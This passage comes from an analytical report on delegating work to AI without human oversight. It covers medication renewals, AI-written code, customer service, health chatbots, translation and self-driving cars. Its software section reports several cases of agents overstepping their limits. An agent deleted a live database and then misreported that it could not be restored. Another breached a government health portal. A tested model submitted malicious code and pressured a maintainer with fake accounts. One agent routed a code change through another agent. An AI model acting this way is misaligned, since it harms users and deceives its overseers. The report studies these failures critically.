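| Low oversight | Not met | A doctor approves every renewal |
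| Net benefit | Not shown | No measured effect on health or missed medication |

The stakes vary too much for a single grade. A mistaken renewal of vitamin E will rarely hurt anyone. A patient with internal bleeding could die if the system renews their blood thinner, and another patient could have a stroke if it wrongly refuses. On the FDA's two axes, renewals would count as autonomous action from stage two onward, and their consequences would range from limited to severe depending on the drug.

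Utah would therefore do better to reduce oversight one class of drugs at a time. Review could remain worthwhile for years longer for blood thinners than for vitamins. The press account was inaccurate, but the rule it described, with 250 prescriptions in each class, is better than the one Utah adopted.

It also matters who pays for mistakes. At the time of the state's review, Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state has proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance. If a company doesn't bear the cost of its errors, its willingness to drop human review is poor evidence that the system is safe.

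Easier renewals could help patients who now go without their medication. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and notes that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also attributes about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medication as prescribed. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. But that 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and easier renewals won't help them much.

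Nobody has yet measured how many missed doses the pilot prevents. The state has only anecdotes about benefits such as round-the-clock service and support for several languages, and it scheduled most outcome measures for later stages. Pavelle says that repeat use is "off the charts", which shows that patients find the service convenient. But the JAMA Health Forum commentary points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, so someone who renews online may miss a test that would have found a new illness.

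A randomised trial could settle much of this. The state could offer the service to half of the patients who ask for it, leave the others with their usual options, and compare the days each group spends without medication and their hospital visits. It could run the trial in stage one, since the service is nearly as convenient when a doctor approves renewals promptly, and the later stages mainly save doctors' time.

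The people running the pilot are therefore not yet trusting a language model to do important work alone. Continuing it with a doctor's approval seems reasonable, because the early results are good and patients without a doctor have much to gain. But the published evidence would not justify moving the whole drug list to stage two. Even if none of the 1,250 patients in the first two stages came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 0.24%, or 240 in every 100,000 people.

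### UpDoc's narrower delegation

UpDoc, a system that the FDA cleared in June 2026, uses an agent to adjust a patient's medication within limits that a physician has set in advance for that patient. The agent can change doses, which Doctronic's system can't, but the physician's limits restrict the damage from its worst mistake. Doctronic's system has to decide whether the treatment should continue, and a wrong answer can be harmful even at the usual dose.

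An adjustment within the limits can still be wrong. An agent could raise an insulin dose by a permitted amount on a day when the patient is too ill to eat. An evaluator would need to know how often that happens and how quickly somebody would notice.

The two systems also have different legal bases. Doctronic relies on a state waiver and treats its service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts think it also needs the FDA's permission, and its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought that permission.

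A small Stanford trial had already tested the kind of delegation UpDoc uses. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports on 32 adults who needed to start or adjust a daily insulin dose. Half were randomly assigned to use a voice assistant at home that changed the dose under a protocol set by their clinician. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients using the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 who received usual care.

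The trial measured what happened to patients, which the Utah results do not. But it ended in 2022, so it tested software much older than the product the FDA cleared, and 16 patients are too few to reveal a rare but dangerous overdose.

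## Software: code and agents that act without line-by-line review

At some software companies, language models write most of the code, other copies of the models review it, and some of it reaches customers without a person having read it. This is less oversight than in Utah, where a doctor still approves every prescription renewal. Software made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, and is probably the field where models do the most work on their own.

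### How much code nobody reads

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared program as a "pull request". Colleagues read and comment on it, then someone merges it into the main version.

Claude now writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), and about 80% of the code across Anthropic, according to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. At Google, AI generated 75% of new production code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving it, according to Blake's *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (2026).

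These shares are a poor measure of how much work the models have taken over. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* warns that the share of code written by AI doesn't directly show how much faster engineers work. It also concludes that a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code had probably not come true when he appeared to call it "absolutely true".

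Figures for code that nobody read are scarcer. Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that an Anthropic agent lands 65% of that team's product changes. But an agent can merge a change that a person has already approved, so this figure doesn't measure the share that nobody read. Clinton reports that Intercom, which makes customer-service software, approves 19% of its pull requests automatically, which is a closer measure.

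Amplifying (2026) looked at 268 changes that agents had made to significant public projects and found a human reviewer for only 45.5% of them. The developer who set the task may have read some of the others before merging them. Nearly all changes by Cursor and Copilot's agent went through review, while Codex and Devin merged most of their own changes.

Most companies delegate much less work to agents. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 software companies and found that agents accounted for 10.8% of merge requests in March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

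### Why software suits delegation

Programmers can run a changed program thousands of times before any customer uses it. Automatic tests compare its results with the expected ones, and a failed test can block the merge. If a bad change gets through, engineers can often restore the old version within minutes.

@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* describes how the Claude Code team uses both advantages. Claude tests its own change, and a second agent, which starts without the first one's working notes, reviews it. Several more agents search for bugs, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A classifier sorts the change by risk. Low-risk changes, such as new documentation or a feature that only staff can see, need no human approval if they pass the automatic reviews. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest need approval from two. Anthropic's employees usually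 get new behaviour first, and the team can switch it off without issuing a new release.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that the team aims for the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of incidents or "reverts", changes that engineers had to undo. This is a sensible way to reduce oversight, because the team keeps measuring failures after people stop reading the code. Anthropic also has people check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted towards risky changes. Its security team tests new AI reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them, much as the clinics could plant fake emergencies among their "routine" messages.

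The process depends heavily on the classifier. Suppose a project receives 1,000 changes a day, 50 of them risky, and the classifier marks 1% of the risky ones as low-risk. The project then accepts one risky change unread every two days, on average. The team uses a second classifier to look for such cases, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

Using several AI reviewers may also provide less protection than expected. Clinton says that agents with narrow, separate jobs "do not share biases and blindspots". Separate jobs do stop one agent's reasoning from misleading another, but agents that run on the same model probably still share its gaps in knowledge.

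People may also find it harder to resume the work themselves. InfoQ reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's code. This matters little while the agents work well, but it could become a serious problem if they all fail in the same way.

### What the defect records show

Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that the number of pull requests merged by the Claude Code team more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that faster merging did not make the average change worse, but it doesn't show that users encountered fewer bad changes. If merges exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%.

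A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault, so a security hole can go unnoticed for years and never appear in the figures. The comparison is before-and-after, and Anthropic's models and review process were both changing over that period.

Intercom doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%, according to Clinton, though Anthropic, which sells Claude, chose that example. The same article gives a less flattering but more informative figure: Anthropic's current automatic reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That is a real improvement, because those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time and so were harder to catch than average. But the reviews would still have missed about two-thirds of the bugs that caused those incidents.

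Independent studies are less encouraging, though mostly older. Blake reports that Veracode, a security company, found in 2025 that AI-generated code passed security checks only 55% of the time. Veracode chose tasks that invite known kinds of security flaw, so the pass rate for ordinary code should be higher. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared 470 pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many problems in the AI-written ones. Models have improved since then. In the opinion of staff at Anthropic, which sells Claude, Claude's code was roughly equal to human code by mid-2026, after being "somewhat worse" in late 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

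The Harvard study suggests that the gains at most companies were small up to March 2026. After introducing coding agents, companies produced 30% more lines of code, but their releases did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Merging a request took 49% longer, and reviewers asked for changes to nearly twice the share of requests. Reviewers may have been stricter with AI's code, or the code may have needed more work, but either way people used the time the agents had saved to review and fix code.

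Many companies couldn't say whether their own agents were reliable. In a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

In the same survey, 82% said people still check most or all AI-written code, but 58% understood only its general intent, according to Inc. Russia. Only 22% said their companies track defects found after release. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* cites a finding that half of developers don't check AI-written code because it takes longer than checking a colleague's. If a company doesn't review AI-written code or track its defects, it has no grounds for trusting that code.

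### Whole jobs instead of single changes

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents can deliver finished work. Mazeika and colleagues collected projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, gave agents the same instructions and files, and had people compare each result with the freelancer's. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work was judged at least as good.

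The best agent's score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the later score, which Claude Fable 5.2 achieved, and gives about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The index covers freelance work in general, including design, architecture and video, so it doesn't measure coding skill specifically. It offers a contrast with software because no automatic test can tell whether an animation looks right or a floor plan suits the client, so a person has to check. A client who checks the results and rejects the bad ones could gain a lot from an agent that succeeds 41% of the time, but one who accepted everything unseen would get worse work than a freelancer's in nearly six projects out of ten.

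### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

For some high-stakes software, an automatic check can do better than a test. A library is code that many other programs reuse, so one flaw in it can expose all of them to attack. Engineers often look for such flaws by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can't try every input, because the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

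Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the verification company Theorem that replaced some fuzz testing with proof. Claude turned existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries into mathematical statements about the compiled programs. It then wrote a proof of each statement, which the proof checker Rocq accepted or rejected. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the program will finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes.

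The work took a few weeks. People needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel, though they proved far more than that it wouldn't crash. Claude also found and patched bugs. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. A fuzzer would be unlikely to find it.

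The proofs hold within a model of a computer that runs one thread at a time on a RISC-V processor under Linux. Most phones and laptops use other processors, and many programs run several threads at once. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies to the patched version, so it doesn't protect anyone still running the old one.

The largest omission is whether the program behaves correctly. A payroll program that never crashes can still pay everyone the wrong amount. Engineers call this a logic bug, and finding one requires knowing what the program is supposed to do.

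Anthropic tested its models on 21 bugs that developers had already disclosed in four open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing the source code alone. When the researchers also told it which rule the code was meant to follow, it found 20. A bug counted as found if the model succeeded in any of three attempts, so a single review would probably find fewer.

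A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the bugs from the code alone. It may have memorized some of them, since recent models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled. An AI reviewer is therefore useful on a security-critical library, but its approval is weak evidence that no logic bugs remain.

The jump from 11 to 20 suggests that stating the rule is the hard part. Metz argues in *Cyber Defence* that proofs have the same difficulty, because somebody must first specify how the software should behave, and designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong in use.

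A specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), one side of a public dispute, examines a cryptography library made by Cryspen. It reports that the library's formal specification had, since August 2024, described a different calculation from the US standard it was supposed to follow. It also reports that the developers had set the proof checker to assume that part of the code matched the specification, while a status page listed that part as verified. If this account is right, even a complete proof would have shown only that the code contained the same mistake as the specification. Anyone relying on a proof should have an expert read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof, and check for unproved assumptions.

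### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no changes without permission. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies, and then wrongly said that nobody could restore it. Lemkin recovered the data. Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses for development from live ones.

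By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the June breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

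In July the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The model had internet access during the test and its safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off, so ordinary customers would be less likely to see such behaviour. Still, when the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

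These agents had enough skill for their work, but they went beyond what people had asked for or allowed, and a more skilful agent won't necessarily avoid that. The usual measures of reliability can miss this problem, because an agent that completes a task by using access it wasn't supposed to have counts as a success unless somebody also records broken rules. The Princeton group scored safety separately from accuracy for this reason.

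The incidents are weak evidence of how often such failures occur. Nineteen cases would be alarming among 10,000 tasks but much less so among 10 billion, and published cases include only those that somebody noticed. But with enough tasks, even a tiny failure rate produces repeated failures. According to @IT, changes to Anthropic's shared code rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day by September 2026. If an agent exceeded its permissions in one of every million changes, the company would have about 11 such cases a year at the September rate.

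The mild outcomes shouldn't lower the grade for stakes. Lemkin could restore the data, but somebody whose medical records leak can't make them private again. The Medicare case also shows how weak after-the-fact oversight can be, since about three months passed before the government knew there was anything to investigate.

These were largely failures of ordinary security. A competent company doesn't give a new employee permission to delete its live database, and an agent without that permission can't delete it. Limits on access are often the cheapest protection available, but they are harder to set than they look because agents can ask one another for help.

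Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigates faults. It can read logs, write documents and post messages, but it can't change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another copy of Claude that could change code, asking it to release a fix. A human check stopped the change. Clinton concluded that engineers should limit what agents can reach and do, including through other agents, rather than rely on the instructions they give a model.

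### A verdict for each kind of work

| Kind of work | Reliability | Scale | Stakes | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine changes | Good where companies track reverts and incidents | Thousands of changes a day at the largest users | Mostly low | Low |
| Security-critical libraries: properties with a proof | Near certain within the proof's assumptions | 123 libraries | High | Low, because a proof checker replaces the reader |
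| Security-critical libraries: everything else | AI reviewers still miss logic bugs | Unclear | High | Should stay high |
| Live systems | Skilled, but not shown to stay within limits | Growing | High | Still needed for changes that are hard to undo |

Routine code changes are the clearest case of people giving work to language models without checking each result. A company that tests every change, releases it in stages and counts its failures has good reason to do this. But the work fails the high-stakes condition almost by design, because the company skips human review only for changes that can do little harm. A company new to this could start with the "observe-only" mode that Anthropic recommends to most customers, in which the system reports what it would approve and people still decide.

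The libraries with proofs come closest to meeting all four conditions. The stakes are high, nobody needs to read the proof, and the result is more certain than a human review could make it. The main doubt is scale, because a published proof may cover a version that nobody uses, and the proofs don't yet apply to the processors in most people's devices. The benefit will depend on whether maintainers adopt the patches and keep the proofs up to date as the code changes. For properties that nobody has proved, a person who understands the library should still read the change.

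Agents can be very useful on live systems. The Next Web reported that when an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. An engineer would normally have needed two or three days. Finding a fault requires much less access than changing the system, so a company can let an agent diagnose problems without letting it make changes. A person should approve each specific deletion, payment or release of private data. Preferably, that person should see few such requests, since users of Claude Code approve nearly all the requests they get.

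## Customer service, public advice, translation and driving

Companies can't test a customer-service chatbot's answers in advance the way software engineers can repeatedly test a change before anyone depends on it, because each customer words the problem differently and reads the answer immediately. They accept this largely because a wrong answer about a parcel or a refund usually does little harm.

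### Customer service at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* gives the company's figures for the first month. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. Customers resolved their issues in less than 2 minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

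Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that by November 2025 the company's assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million (Observer, *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report*, 2025). The number of customers it might have to serve is still growing. Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active customers for the third quarter of 2026.

These figures establish the assistant's scale, but none of them measures how often it makes mistakes. The fall in repeat inquiries suggests that the assistant solved more problems the first time, although some customers may have given up instead of asking again. Average satisfaction could be equal even if the assistant served a small group of customers badly.

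Even Klarna's staffing comparison, "the work of 850 people", depends on how the company counts. Klarna first claimed that 2.3 million conversations equaled the monthly work of 700 people, or about 3,300 conversations each. Siemiatkowski later equated 1.3 million "errands" a month with about 800 people, or about 1,600 each. An errand may take longer than a conversation, or the later cases may have been harder.

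Siemiatkowski said that headlines in 2025 were wrong to suggest Klarna was giving up on the assistant and going back to people. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* explains that the company was hiring people for "higher-end" conversations it had previously outsourced, while also giving the assistant more to do. At launch, the assistant couldn't tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service.

This partial return to human staff is weak evidence that the assistant failed, but it does suggest that the two-thirds of chats it handled were easier on average than the rest. If easy cases go to the assistant and hard ones to people, the assistant's average results will look better than the staff's even if both are equally good at every kind of case. To compare them fairly, Klarna would need to measure both on the same kinds of request, preferably by assigning some requests at random.

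### Who pays for a chatbot's mistake

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. But the airline did not allow claims after travel, and it refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

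Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

The Air Canada case is useful for judging oversight, because a company that has to pay for its chatbot's errors has a reason to look for them. That reason is weaker when few misled customers pursue a claim. Moffatt applied for the refund within days of the first flight and won 15 months later, for a total of about C$812. If only one misled customer in 100 goes that far, an error of this size costs the airline about C$8 per misled customer, while each of the other 99 loses about C$650. The case is no evidence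 of how often language models make such mistakes, since Air Canada did not disclose what kind of chatbot it used.

Customer service like Klarna's therefore clearly meets the conditions of scale and low oversight. It is plausibly reliable, but the evidence for this is the company's own figures. The stakes are mostly too low, though a wrong answer about when a payment is due could lead to a late fee for someone short of money. The net effect is probably positive, since customers get quick answers at any hour and Klarna saves money.

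### Health questions to chatbots

About one in six American adults, or more than 40 million people, asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month. No professional is present, and some of the questions are urgent.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether people make better medical decisions with help from a language model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

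| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using the models chose the right response no more often than the control group, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group.

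Much of the loss happened in conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, and users often left it out of their final answer. Small differences in wording also mattered. When two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one model told the first to lie down in a dark room, and the other correctly sent the second to emergency care.

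Exam scores didn't predict these failures. Tests in which a second language model played the patient didn't predict them either, because the simulated patients did better than real ones and varied less. Developers therefore have to test a health chatbot with real people to find out whether it helps.

CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* points out two important limits of the study. People may describe their own symptoms differently from those of an invented patient. The models were also old, and OpenAI says that its model in the study has since been retired and that its newer ones are much better at health questions. A better model could ask for the missing details. But the failure lay partly in communication, so better medical knowledge alone might not fix it, and nobody should assume that the newer models help people until they have been tested in a similar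 trial.

Tests of more recent models show how much the result depends on the question format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six models on judging how urgently a patient needed care. They were right 65% of the time when they had to choose one of four letters and 72% of the time when the question was worded naturally. GPT-5.3 Instant, the best known of the newer models, improved from 73% to 81.5%. A low score in a rigid test may therefore exaggerate how badly a chatbot would do in use, although many patients would get the wrong advice even at the higher rates.

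Models can also err on the side of caution. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies in a set of 112 cases but judged urgency correctly in only 42% of the whole set, because it tended to overstate it. Overstating urgency is safer for any one patient than understating it, though a person who has had several false alarms may ignore the next warning. With only 28 emergencies in the set, the model's true miss rate could still be as high as 12%.

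Doctors and researchers keep finding bad answers to medical questions. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, describes a test in which a fifth of the answers from five widely used chatbots were "highly problematic". Such tests count wrong answers but not the people injured by them. A chatbot's operator could begin to measure the harm by asking a random sample of users, a week after they got advice, what they did and how they are. Without such follow-up, nobody knows how much harm the chatbots do or how much they help people who would otherwise have had no advice.

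### New York City's business chatbot

A government gives a chatbot authority by offering it to the public. New York City built one on Microsoft's cloud platform to help small businesses with city rules, and in 2024 reporters at The Markup and THE CITY found that it was advising them to break the law. Wilkins gives two examples in *Fight City Hall*. Its answers wrongly stated that an employer could take a share of workers' tips and that a shop could refuse cash, although the city had banned cashless shops in 2020. The answer about tips summarised the rule correctly and then contradicted it.

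The city left the chatbot online (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). It called the chatbot "a beta product" and told users to check every answer and not to treat any of them as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024). A few weeks earlier, the Canadian tribunal had taken the opposite position, holding that customers shouldn't have to double-check. The city's warning also removed most of the chatbot's value, because a shopkeeper who has to check each answer against the official page might as well start with that page.

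The city later improved some answers and seemed to restrict which questions the chatbot would answer. It had removed the chatbot by 4 February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), almost two years after the first reports. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had put its cost at around half a million dollars, StateScoop reports.

A deployment can therefore run for a long time with little oversight and known errors. Its survival was not evidence of quality, because the officials who kept it running did not suffer the consequences of its mistakes. Governments are still trying chatbots. The US government has one at America.gov, and Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, got both right and wrong answers to 37 questions on subjects such as autism and vaccines.

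### Advice that a person may ignore

The person who asks for advice can always ignore it. On one view, that person is the human in the loop, so a chatbot that only advises is never unsupervised. The dispute over what counts as safety-critical was largely about this view.

Of the three fractions that measure oversight, two are high here, because the user sees every answer and can usually still decide not to follow it. Oversight therefore depends mainly on the third, how often the user recognises a wrong answer. Bean and colleagues' data give a rough measure of this. Of the conditions that the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that participants listed after the conversation. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average and participants listed only 1.33, so participants discarded many suggestions, but they discarded correct ones almost as readily as incorrect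 ones.

When someone without medical training asks a model a medical question, their freedom to ignore the advice provides very little oversight, so anyone judging the model's impact should treat the advice as nearly unsupervised. The same answer given to a doctor would count as supervised if tests showed that doctors catch the errors. Restaurant advice differs from both because the user finds out the same evening whether it was good.

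The freedom to ignore advice still matters when deciding who is to blame. An employer who keeps workers' tips because a chatbot approved has broken the law, and could have looked up the rule. But the workers lose their money whoever is to blame, and they never had a chance to ignore the advice. When advice affects third parties, anyone assessing the model's impact should ask whether those people can find out about an error and get it reversed, as with any other decision made about them.

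Health advice therefore meets the conditions of scale and limited oversight, and the stakes are high for some questions. Neither its reliability with real users nor a net benefit has been shown. The city's chatbot was unreliable, and its users had no good reason to rely on it.

### Translation without a second reader

People were using machine translation without anyone checking the output long before chatbots. Google reported in 2016 that Google Translate was handling more than 100 billion words a day. Most of this was probably low-stakes text, such as menus and foreign news stories. But nurses, police officers and asylum seekers can use the same tool when they can't find an interpreter.

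The best-known measurements of translation accuracy come from hospitals. Khoong and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2019) ran 100 sets of emergency-department discharge instructions, 647 sentences in all, through Google Translate. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones contained errors that could cause significant harm.

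A patient reads the whole sheet, so the rate per sentence understates the risk. With six or seven sentences per sheet, and if errors occur independently, about one in eight Spanish sheets and two in five Chinese sheets would contain at least one potentially harmful error. The shares would be lower if errors cluster in badly written sheets.

Courts have dealt with similar failures. In 2018 a federal judge in Kansas excluded drug evidence from a car search because a police officer had used Google Translate to ask the Spanish-speaking driver for permission. The Spanish question could mean "Can I find the car?", so the judge was not satisfied that the driver had understood and agreed. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that a US court had rejected an Afghan refugee's asylum claim because the written statement didn't match the interviews. A translation tool had apparently changed "I"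 to "we".

The driver had a lawyer and a hearing, so someone examined the translation before it could do more harm. In the refugee's case, no one found the error until after the court had refused the claim. Few patients who took the wrong dose because of a mistranslated sheet would learn the cause.

Low oversight is weak evidence that a model's translations are reliable, because the people using them can't check them. A doctor and a patient who need a translator can each read only one of the two languages, so neither can recognise a wrong sentence. Translating the text back into English catches some errors, but a mistake in the second translation can hide one in the first.

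A 2024 US regulation requires healthcare providers that receive federal funding to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical text. The rule implies that people had dropped oversight too early, at least for discharge sheets. The measurements support this, although they come from older software. Current language models are probably much better, particularly in widely spoken languages, but a hospital would need results for the languages its own patients read, because good translation into Spanish is weak evidence of good translation into Pashto.

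The value of a machine translation also depends on the alternative. A sheet with a 2% error rate per sentence is a poor replacement for a professional translation but may be much better than a sheet the patient can't read at all. Machine translation has been used at scale with little oversight for longer than any other use here. In hospitals and courts, where the stakes are high, it is the oldest case of people dropping oversight before showing that the system was reliable.

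### Driving

Self-driving taxis show what good evidence for unsupervised work looks like, though they are not chatbots. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. When Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such a fleet would have to drive to show it was safe, the cars had covered 1.3 million miles. Waymo now reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in five areas of the United States.

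The company compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The two middle columns are calculated from its published differences.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

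Even the smallest count, three crashes, is evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers. A fleet that averages up to about nine over this distance could have only three by luck, but nine would still be 85% fewer than human drivers would have. The count could be slightly low, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

The human baseline comes from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles on the same types of road, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury figures because about 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

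The most recent peer-reviewed version, Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It reports significantly lower rates than the human benchmarks for all three outcomes, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025) gives the reduction in serious injuries as 85%.

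Waymo's researchers did that work, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides one from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The researchers read the reports of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

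This comparison probably favours the human drivers, because Teoh and colleagues counted all reportable Waymo crashes but only the human crashes that people actually reported, and about half of all crashes go unreported. Waymo's results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

Insurance claims are a third kind of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. The reduction was 90% when compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, so having newer cars seems to explain little of the gap.

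### How much people help the cars

Waymo employs remote staff who can see what a car's cameras see and answer its questions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the staff don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and that a car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which were giving more than 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of staff time per ride.

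So the cars must do nearly all of the driving alone, but two minutes could still cover the hardest moment of every trip. Knowing how often cars request help would settle this. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, for that figure, and all of them refused to provide it (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus because a remote worker gave it wrong information and the car did not reject it. The crash record covers cars and remote staff together, so it doesn't show how well the software would drive alone.

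### What the crash record leaves out

Crash counts don't include cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles around school buses, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. Waymo announced a recall and updated its software in late 2025, but most of the incidents that regulators are examining happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations for school bus violations since March 2026.

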